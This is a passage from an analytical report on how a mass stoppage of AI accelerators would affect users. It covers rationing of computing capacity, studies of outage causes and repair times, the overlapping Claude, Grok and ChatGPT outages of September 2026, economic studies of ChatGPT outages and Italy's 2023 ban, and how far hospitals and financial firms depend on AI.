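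Giving some customers priority deepens the shortage for the rest. If priority customers account for 15 of the 42 units of demand and are fully served, 9 of the 24 surviving units of capacity remain for the other 27 units of demand, and ordinary customers would get an answer to one request in three. Priority normally depends on the contract, so a clinic with an ordinary subscription could wait behind an advertising agency that pays for faster service.

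Paying for priority processing doesn't always prevent delays. During OpenAI's failure on 2 June, customers with priority processing also waited longer, because the delay arose in a system that their requests had to pass through before reaching a model.

Moving requests to smaller models is the gentlest way to ration capacity. If a provider moved 48% of the work to a model that needs a tenth of the compute, 24 units would be enough to answer everyone. Many users with simple questions might not notice. Others would get worse answers without knowing why, since a request sent to a weaker model appears to succeed. Pandey and Singh list such unannounced switches among possible failures, but they searched for a well-documented case and found none, despite many complaints that models had got worse.

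Rationing can last for weeks when a provider has no spare capacity. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI took 22 days to fully resolve an April 2025 capacity shortage at Sora, its video generator. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and few people depend on it for work, so Sora was probably an easy service to ration.

### Causes and repair times of everyday outages

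Most outages of AI services have causes other than a shortage of chips. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records of hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and traced the causes of a smaller set of severe ones. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out accelerators or faults in networks and storage, caused 27% of these severe incidents. Wrong settings caused 25%, bugs in code 22%, mistakes by customers 14% and mistakes by operators 13%. In one case, engineers doing maintenance had set up far fewer copies of a model than users needed.

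Settings, bugs and operator mistakes together caused 59% of these incidents. A faulty rule sent to many chips would be the same ordinary kind of accident, but with much wider effects.

Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended 15% of the incidents by going back to an earlier version and fewer than 8% by correcting code, which takes longer. Going back would not be possible on accelerators that reject older firmware. On average, AI incidents took 72% longer to bring under control than incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, discovered 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% in the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap.

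*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines newer Microsoft records, covering 156 incidents from April to June 2025. The software that runs the models was at fault in 60% of cases, mostly because requests timed out or the system ran out of resources. The median time to bring an incident under control was 8 hours in April, 7 in May and 6 in June. The slowest quarter took more than 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents automatically, but engineers still had to decide what to do about most of them, including the 48% that needed no repair.

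These incidents provide little evidence about very large failures. Microsoft grades severity from 0, the worst, to 4, and the sample contains only incidents graded 2 or slightly less severe. In 96% of them, the problem affected only one endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. Engineers could often send requests somewhere else.

Public outage records cover more companies but contain less detail. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compiled status-page reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, totaling 5,185 minutes, an average of about 74 minutes each. Major outages, which affect most users, made up roughly a third of that time.

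Diagnosis can take far longer than repair. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, OpenAI needed 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the problem, 10 minutes to apply a fix and 7 minutes to confirm that it worked. The 4-hour version of the reference case is therefore plausible if engineers can reverse the mistake as soon as they find it, but optimistic if they have to write new firmware and collect signatures from several governments.

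Companies' uptime figures understate how long outages last for users. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI gives a partial outage 30% of the weight of a major one, so an hour of partial outage counts the same as 18 minutes of complete failure. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptime figures of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website in September 2026, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime.

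Disruptions have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports Ookla's analysis of complaints that Americans sent to the outage-tracking site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days when a service received more than 10 times its usual number of complaints. Four large AI apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. User growth may account for some of the increase, but many customers clearly have experience of losing an AI service for part of a day.

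### The outages of 3 September 2026

Losing several services at once is much rarer. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give most of the times below, converted to UTC. The end time of Grok's outage is calculated from the duration of 3 hours and 37 minutes given in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

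| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 13:23 | 16:16 | an infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | about 17:07 | an outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | about 14:43 | first fix at about 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | a routing error |

Claude's errors affected several models across its website, coding agent and API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. Anthropic did not name an outside supplier. Grok failed on the web, phones and the social network X, and in SpaceXAI's API for both halves of the United States. SpaceXAI apologised to its users and its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name.

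OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, and it recorded another period of errors after the first fix. All three companies had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, or about an hour and a half counting the later ChatGPT errors.

The Memphis failure seems the most likely cause of Claude's outage, because Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. But neither company has confirmed the connection. If Anthropic had the whole building, a fault confined to it should not have stopped Grok, so either the failure reached other SpaceXAI facilities in the area or Grok still depended on equipment in the building. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* notes that SpaceXAI had published no root cause, and no later explanation appears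 to have established one.

Some users on X suggested that ChatGPT failed because people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded it, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, and a shortage at one company could spread to another, as calculated above. However, OpenAI mentioned only the routing error in its explanation. A surge of new users might have exposed such an error, but there is no published evidence that it did.

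A fault at a shared cloud or network supplier looks less likely. CircleID reports that the public status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time. People also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

Businesses commonly pay for two AI services, such as Claude and Grok, so that they can switch if one fails. The arrangement in Memphis weakens this precaution, whatever the cause of the failure, because Anthropic rents accelerators from the company that makes Grok. An accident at that company could remove some of the capacity behind both services. Anthropic would keep part of its service running, because it also gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but its customers can't easily tell whose hardware is handling their requests.

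The outages were far smaller than the reference case. SpaceXAI's entire fleet made up less than 4% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so losing all of it would have been about one-sixteenth the size of the reference case. Most users could also switch to another service. ChatGPT was working normally for the first 80 minutes, and Gemini and many open-weight models remained available to most people throughout. None of the outages described here shows how services or their users behave when the remaining providers have no spare capacity.

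### Failed recoveries and physical damage

OpenAI's services failed twice on 25 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that users could not log in because a configuration update didn't match the running version of an internal service. Engineers withdrew the update after 51 minutes. An hour and a half later, an automatic system reinstalled it because a bug had stopped the engineers' block from working. The second failure lasted 34 minutes.

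The same mistake would be more serious with an updatable rule. Operators would have to remove the faulty version from every server offering it, or recovered chips could install it and stop again.

Two days earlier, automatic defences had interrupted a different recovery. OpenAI (2026) reports that a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended, which cut off one region. OpenAI moved traffic to other regions, and the supplier reversed the change. Then the supplier's protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with requests, began blocking traffic in additional regions. Full recovery came 6 hours and 42 minutes after the first errors and about 3 hours after the original fault was fixed. After a mass stoppage, similar defences could misclassify a sudden rush of returning users as an attack.

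In all these cases engineers could repair the service remotely, but they could not do so after strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Improve the News' *Claude AI suffers major outage amid popularity surge* (2026) reports that objects hit one facility and started a fire, which forced a complete power shutdown and disrupted the computing and network services Amazon rents out there. It also attributes an outage of Claude to the strike, but that connection is unproven. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could move their work, but Amazon could not restart the machines in the building until people could enter it safely, inspect the damage and restore the power.

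The 30-day version of the reference case would also need people on site, and in far more places. If a typical chip is equivalent to two H100s and a server holds eight chips, 24 million H100-equivalents fill 1.5 million servers. Resetting them all at half an hour each would take 750,000 hours. Finishing within 30 days would need about 3,100 technicians working eight hours every day, all with access to the right buildings and a fix that worked the first time.

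## What people did when AI was taken away: natural experiments

Economists have studied what people do when they lose AI by comparing their work and trading with and without access to ChatGPT. Most of the evidence comes from outages in 2023 and 2024 and from Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Average activity usually fell by less than 10%, and in some comparisons it didn't fall at all. Mass throttling could have a larger effect, mainly because people now use AI far more.

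### Why a sudden loss of access is informative

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some people or at some times, much as a planned experiment would. Comparing AI users with non-users reveals little about the effects of AI, because the users may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) adds that people adopt AI at different times, so early adopters have had longer to benefit, which can distort an average across all users. A sudden outage largely avoids both problems because it cuts everyone off at the same moment, for reasons unrelated to their work. Planned experiments have also become harder to run, since some developers are now unwilling to work without AI.

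Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened if access had continued. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used it to study software developers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. After Italy's ban, the share of Italian developers who published a new version of their software on a given day fell by about 1.0 percentage point, while the share in Austria and France rose by 0.2 points. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore a drop of 1.2 points.

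The method assumes that Italians would otherwise have followed the same trend as their neighbours. Researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event. They also run placebo tests, which repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened or for an activity that AI shouldn't affect. If a placebo test shows an effect, something other than the loss of AI is probably influencing the results.

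### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock markets suit this kind of study because they record precisely when each trade takes place. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to 4 hours. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked, give different figures for the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%.

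Chong reports that the decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just released news, which gave investors more to digest. The researchers also searched news reports to check that no other services had failed at the same times. Chong cites earlier research in which share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The decline during ChatGPT outages was similar in size, which is surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old. There were only eight outages, so a couple of unusually quiet afternoons could have influenced the result.

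*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied more outages but only retail investors, who trade for themselves. It examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, which controls for differences between companies and the normal pattern of the trading day. Across 2,340 shares, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%. The drop persisted when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect. Still, the standard error implies a wide 95% range for the fall in volume, from about 1% to 10%.

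Both research teams found that prices moved less during outages, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues think fewer people were trading on a good understanding of the news. The other team (He) thinks ChatGPT normally gives many small investors similar answers, so they trade in the same direction and overreact together. In that team's data, one common factor explained 17% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 11% during outages.

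Other evidence suggests investors do use ChatGPT to interpret news. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades tended to follow the sentiment AI found in news, and that this pattern weakened during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to reflect information during outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also uses outages to support its finding that hedge funds gain from relying on AI.

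Lower volume is good evidence that investors used ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish much about economic harm. An investor may place the same trade an hour later and, if He is right about overreaction, may even do better without the chatbot. Losing chatbots for 4 hours would probably reduce share trading somewhat. We can't infer from these studies what would happen if trading firms also lost their own AI systems, which kept running during ChatGPT's outages.

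### What developers did during Italy's ban

In March 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy from 31 March until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found no earlier press report that a ban was coming, so users had little chance to prepare.

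GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, keeps a public, time-stamped record of their work, so researchers could use it to follow the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in 2023 that Italian developers' chance of publishing a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download, fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. On an average day, 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the estimated drop was half of that, or 1.2 percentage points.

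The evidence for this drop is weak. The sample included about 960 Italian developers who listed an organisation, so the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. The 95% range for the drop runs from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers without a listed organisation. Some people may have postponed a release while they looked for a way around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day.

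Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 developers, and this time found no significant change in overall output. Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced developers closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%, but the evidence for this drop is weak. Placebo tests for the weekend before the study period and the week before Good Friday in 2022 didn't show the same pattern.

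Losing AI may have improved some people's work because its answers were often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 52% of 517 programming questions, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners would have been especially likely to waste time on a bad answer. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, so an outage now would be much less likely to help beginners.

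Bonabi and colleagues instead found that Italian developers became less productive during the ban. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and matched Italians with similar developers in the other two countries. They measured productivity by adding up the projects a developer started, the code changes saved and the changes proposed to other projects. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban, or about 0.4 actions a week for the average Italian developer. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this result is only weakly significant.

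| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for main result | 2 workdays before, 2 after | 4 workdays before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main measure | chance of a release that day | chance of any output that day | number of coding actions per week |
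| Overall effect of the ban | −50% | no significant change | −6.4% |

### Why studies of the same ban disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the length of the studies. Programming projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days may be too short to see the full effect of losing a tool. But study length can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly results show a fall of 7.9% in the first week, roughly the period in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect.

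The choice of outcome may also matter. If a developer saves three changes in a day instead of six, the count of coding actions halves, but a measure of whether the developer produced anything that day does not change. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and report broadly similar results.

Chance could explain much of the difference in the overall figures. The 95% range around the 6.4% loss is about 2% to 10%. For the 2024 estimate, the range is from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the probability of producing anything. The two measures aren't identical, but a true loss of around 3% would fit both ranges.

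The results for beginners are harder to reconcile. One paper defines beginners as everyone who joined since 2017, about half the sample, and the other as only the newest quarter of developers. Very new developers may have depended on ChatGPT more, but this hardly explains why one group gained and the other lost. For a month-long stoppage, the estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is more relevant because it covers the whole ban and measures the amount of work.

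Some people kept using ChatGPT through VPNs during the ban but were still counted as having lost it, which pulls every estimate towards zero. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPN use made little difference, because their results were similar when they used only the first week of the ban. That check is not very convincing, given how quickly searches for VPNs rose. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that large companies often restrict VPNs on their networks, whereas many open-source programmers are self-employed or work for smaller firms. The ban may therefore have affected office workers more than the developers in these samples.

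The papers also disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. This would be expected if some developers had switched to Copilot, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers.

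### Share prices, analysts and hotel reviews

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how the ban affected company values. They classed companies as more or less exposed by how far ChatGPT could do or improve their staff's work, and matched Italian companies with others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. Shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the ban. A simpler comparison, between exposed and less exposed industries within Italy, gave a gap of 5.5%. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

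The 9% fall is too large to be explained by a month's lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by about 0.6%. Investors must have been worried about something more lasting, such as further restrictions on AI in Italy. The prices of exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation. An accident that engineers were expected to fix would probably cause a smaller fall, unless investors thought it would happen again or lead to new regulation.

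The evidence on financial analysts comes closer to measuring work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Italian analysts issued fewer profit forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. AI-detection software also found less AI-generated text in Italian analysts' reports, so the ban reduced their use of AI despite VPNs.

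The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened when local investors lost ChatGPT. In the US, the gap narrowed during ChatGPT outages, according to both He and an earlier version of *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024). One possible reason for the difference is that foreign investors in Italian shares kept ChatGPT, which gave them an advantage over local ones, whereas in an ordinary outage everyone loses the service together. If so, mass throttling that affected only some AI companies could make markets work less well than a complete loss of AI.

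The ban also affected activities other than office work and software development. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France and found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop computers. This suggests that some people skip optional, low-stakes tasks when AI isn't there to help.

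### Later outages and coding agents

Research on the outages of 2025 and 2026 is scarce. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025. Their paper examines how share prices respond to news, and separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several. A larger effect when several providers fail would suggest that investors normally switch providers during an outage.

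No published study appears to have measured what developers did when a coding agent failed. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, since developers now give agents whole tasks instead of asking a chatbot for a few lines of code. The data for such a study exist. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents, unlike earlier code-completion tools, leave visible traces on GitHub.

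A researcher could compare GitHub activity during a Claude outage with activity at the same hours in previous weeks, and compare Claude's users with developers whose agents still worked. If agents' contributions fell and other code changes rose, people were probably doing some of the work themselves. If both fell, they had probably waited or turned to work that GitHub doesn't record. The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 could help show how much difference it makes to have another agent to switch to.

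### Which way the estimates err for a mass stoppage

The most obvious limitation is age. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, and 700 million by mid-2025, according to He. The average effect of losing a service depends on how many people used it:

average drop = u × (1 − v) × e

Here u is the share of people who used the service, v is the share of those users who got around the loss, and e is the drop in output for a user who lost access. GitHub's records don't show who used ChatGPT, so u and v are guesses. If 30% of Italian developers used it and 20% of those got around the ban, a 6.4% average drop means e was 6.4%/(0.3 × 0.8), or about 27%. If 90% of developers use AI today and all of them lost it, the same e would give an average drop of 24%, almost four times the Italian figure.

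In the reference case, surviving chips could still meet between 57% and 95% of demand by the earlier calculation, depending on how many training chips operators switched to serving users. If output fell in proportion to the share of requests that went unanswered, developers' average output would drop by between 1% and 10%. The Italian estimate lies inside this range only because more people use AI now but fewer of them would lose it completely, and these two differences partly offset each other. If agents have doubled e since 2023, the range becomes 2% to 21%. Overload could make the drop larger, while users who saved their remaining requests for important work would lose less.

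The trading studies cover outages of the right length for the 4-hour version of the reference case, but they probably overstate the lasting loss, because people can do some of the missed work later that day. The Italian ban is a better guide to the 30-day version. Bonabi and colleagues estimate weekly falls of 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, which don't show the steady recovery we would expect if people were adapting. However, these estimates are noisy, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

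Most of these events removed one company's chatbot and left the alternatives working. Investors who switched to another tool would make the measured effect of an outage too small. In Lee's article, Cheng calls the fear that one tool's outage could shut down the market "unwarranted", because large institutions also use competing tools. That is reasonable for an ordinary outage, but mass throttling could disable several tools at once and overload the rest.

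Comparing affected people with unaffected people can also understate the damage. If an Italian developer's delay held up a French colleague on the same project, output fell in both countries, and comparing the two misses the French loss. Many such delays could add up worldwide. Share-price comparisons probably overstate the damage, because exposed Italian companies may have lost business to foreign rivals who still had ChatGPT. A global stoppage would hurt many of those rivals too.

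Chance has probably inflated some of the published effects. Several teams have tested many outcomes of the same ban, so a few would look significant even if the ban had no effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of tests in their 2024 paper, and the gains for less experienced developers largely held up. Their earlier 50% figure came from one of four measures of output and deserves little weight in an estimate for the reference case.

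The people in all these studies could at least try to do the work themselves. Italy's ban left Copilot and other software built on OpenAI's models running. A fault in the chips would also stop programs that call an AI model automatically, with nobody there to notice the failure or take over.

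## How far health, finance and logistics rely on AI accelerators: surveys and records of use

In recent surveys, four-fifths of US hospitals and most British financial firms use AI, but few of them would have to close if accelerators stopped. They would mainly lose software that writes, such as tools that draft clinical notes, answer customers, produce code or fill in forms. Staff could do most of that work, more slowly. The surveys are good evidence of how many organisations use AI, but they contain very little about which chips it runs on or whether the organisations have practised working without it.

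### Three tests of dependence

How badly a mass stoppage would hurt an organisation depends on three things about each of its uses of AI:

- whether it runs on accelerators in data centres
- whether the service that patients or customers need stops without it
- whether staff have a practised fallback, meaning another way of doing the work that they have used recently (a written plan that nobody has tried doesn't count)

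A bank or hospital that uses AI may not rely on accelerators. Many banks check card payments for fraud with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the amount, place and time of a payment. A model with 1,000 trees, each eight questions deep, makes 8,000 comparisons per payment, and an ordinary processor finishes them in well under a thousandth of a second. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion to write a 500-token summary, which is about 12 billion times as much work as the fraud check. Route planning also runs mostly on ordinary processors, which suit the long search through possible orders of stops.

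Surveys often count software as AI whether or not it needs accelerators. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI. Their definition includes models that involve no machine learning, and the questionnaire's example is APACHE IV, a formula that a laptop can calculate, which estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death.

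Using the cloud doesn't necessarily mean using accelerators either, because cloud companies run databases, websites and payment systems on ordinary servers. Those would keep working in the reference case. A hospital could still open its patient records while the feature that summarises them was down.

### Hospitals

US hospitals adopted generative AI faster than they had planned. In 2024, 31.5% used it and another 24.7% planned to within a year (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). By 2025, 61% had it built into their record systems and 77% had it in some form, according to Richwine and colleagues. Those hospitals used it for about four of the eight writing and chatbot tasks the survey covered, so a typical hospital would lose several tools at once if that AI became unavailable.

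The most common use is note-taking. The software records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts the clinical note with a language model. Richwine and colleagues found it in 73% of hospitals. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a similar share, 68%, in a survey of executives at 120 US health systems, which usually run several hospitals each. Far fewer doctors use it. *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that 28% of the 1,692 doctors in the American Medical Association's early 2026 survey used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. A hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the software.

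Note-taking software usually depends on data-centre accelerators, but consultations can go ahead without it. Doctors can type their notes instead, as most did until recently and many still do. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day and the software saves two minutes per patient. Without it, the doctor works 40 minutes longer or sees about 8% fewer patients. A hospital could probably manage that for 3 days with overtime, but over 30 days its waiting lists would grow.

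AI that helps to read scans is older and more varied. Richwine and colleagues found it in 55% of hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that 90% of 43 health systems had deployed it at least partly. This figure is higher probably because a health system counts even if only one of its hospitals uses the AI. Some of these programs run on a computer in the hospital and others in the supplier's data centre. They are generally much smaller than language models, so a single chip can often run them.

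Radiologists can read scans without AI, but they may get to urgent ones later. Triage software detects signs of a stroke or bleeding and moves scans that show them to the front of the queue. If 12 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read, the radiologist finishes the last one after an hour. Doctors who suspect a stroke will phone the radiologist, as they do now. The patients most at risk are those whose bleeding nobody suspected, and a 4-hour stoppage would be long enough to harm some of them.

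Most alerts that a patient is getting worse would keep working without AI accelerators. Seventy percent of hospitals use software to predict risks to inpatients, such as sepsis or a fall. These programs typically use a few dozen measurements from the patient's record, which ordinary processors can handle. Nurses also check vital signs at the bedside. A failure of ordinary computers, like the one the CrowdStrike update caused in 2024, is a much greater danger to these alerts.

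AI drafting of patient messages would fail quickly at many hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that 42% of US hospitals used AI for this, and that 77% of those, or about a third of all US hospitals, relied solely on the company that supplied their record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that AI-drafted replies grew by 80% in a year. Staff can write the replies themselves, and a few hours' delay is usually harmless. Chatbots that talk directly to patients, which 32% of hospitals have, would stop, and those patients would phone instead.

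Losing AI translation could cause trouble sooner. In the American Medical Association's survey, 18% of doctors used AI for translation. A doctor who loses the tool halfway through a consultation can call a human interpreter, but every other doctor who has lost it will be calling at the same time.

Administrative work can wait longer. Forty-five percent of hospitals use AI to suggest billing codes, and a few days without it would mainly delay payment. Thirty percent use it to request insurers' approval for treatment. Delayed approvals could postpone operations, so a 30-day stoppage would affect patients as well as hospitals' cash flow.

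In nearly all these uses, a person acts on what the AI produces. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in healthcare. Only 17 of them specifically mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. If agents take over more of the work, hospitals will have fewer people in place to continue it if the AI becomes unavailable.

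### Banks, insurers and investment firms

The best recent figures for finance come from a survey of 196 British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but the regulators caution that the two groups of firms differ.

The kind of AI that financial firms use has changed more than the number of firms using it. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two categories don't match exactly, but the share of financial AI that needs accelerators has clearly risen a lot.

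Firms still give this AI little power to act alone. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had AI agents and 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules. Only about two firms (2%) had agents that could start and complete actions with little supervision. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

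Fraud scoring would therefore mostly continue in the reference case, because most of it does not run on accelerators. Some banks use larger neural networks that do. A bank that lost such a network could apply fixed rules instead, such as holding large payments to new recipients, but it would miss more fraud and block more honest customers. Language models also help investigators review suspicious cases, and without them a backlog would build up over several days.

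Stock exchanges would keep running too, because they match orders on ordinary computers. Most high-speed automated trading firms also run on ordinary computers. Some investors would trade less, as they did during ChatGPT outages. The effect on firms whose automated strategies use news interpreted by a language model is less certain. A strategy with a rule for missing data would stop trading or trade less, but one without such a rule might keep trading on old information.

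Lenders usually calculate credit scores with formulas or decision trees, so they could still do this without AI accelerators. Language models read documents such as payslips and accounts, and loan applications would take longer without them. A four-hour delay wouldn't matter for most loans, but a three-day delay might cause a family buying a house to miss a deadline.

Customer service would fail much faster. In the detailed part of the British survey, 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and firms' plans for the following year would raise that to 34%. If such an agent handles two-thirds of a bank's enquiries, losing it triples the number that reach human staff. A bank with a call centre may not have tested it at that load.

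Firms had deployed coding and office-productivity agents more widely than other types. Customers would hardly notice their absence at first, but a bank's engineers would, and they might need those tools to repair other systems that the stoppage had disrupted.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Financial firms increasingly buy AI from other companies, especially for important work. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms considered highly material to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships.

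That 79% is a poor guide to the effects of mass throttling. It includes contracts for ordinary servers, which would keep working, and it isn't broken down by chip. A bank could use two AI companies and two cloud companies and still run everything on Nvidia accelerators. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, identifies specialised chips as the most concentrated part of the generative AI supply chain.

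The Board suggests that open-weight models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers, because an institution can store and run them on its own machines. This would help if an AI company failed, but not if the institution's own chips received the same faulty update. A small model that runs on ordinary processors would be a more independent backup, though slower and less capable.

In late 2025, the Board thought that financial institutions made only limited use of generative AI for critical functions. It relied partly on 28 survey responses, nearly all from national authorities. Those authorities had trouble measuring how critical AI was. This requires knowing in detail how the software fits into each firm's operations, which is hard to learn from a questionnaire. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year. The Board's conclusion is probably right for payments and trading,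 but AI use has grown quickly since then.

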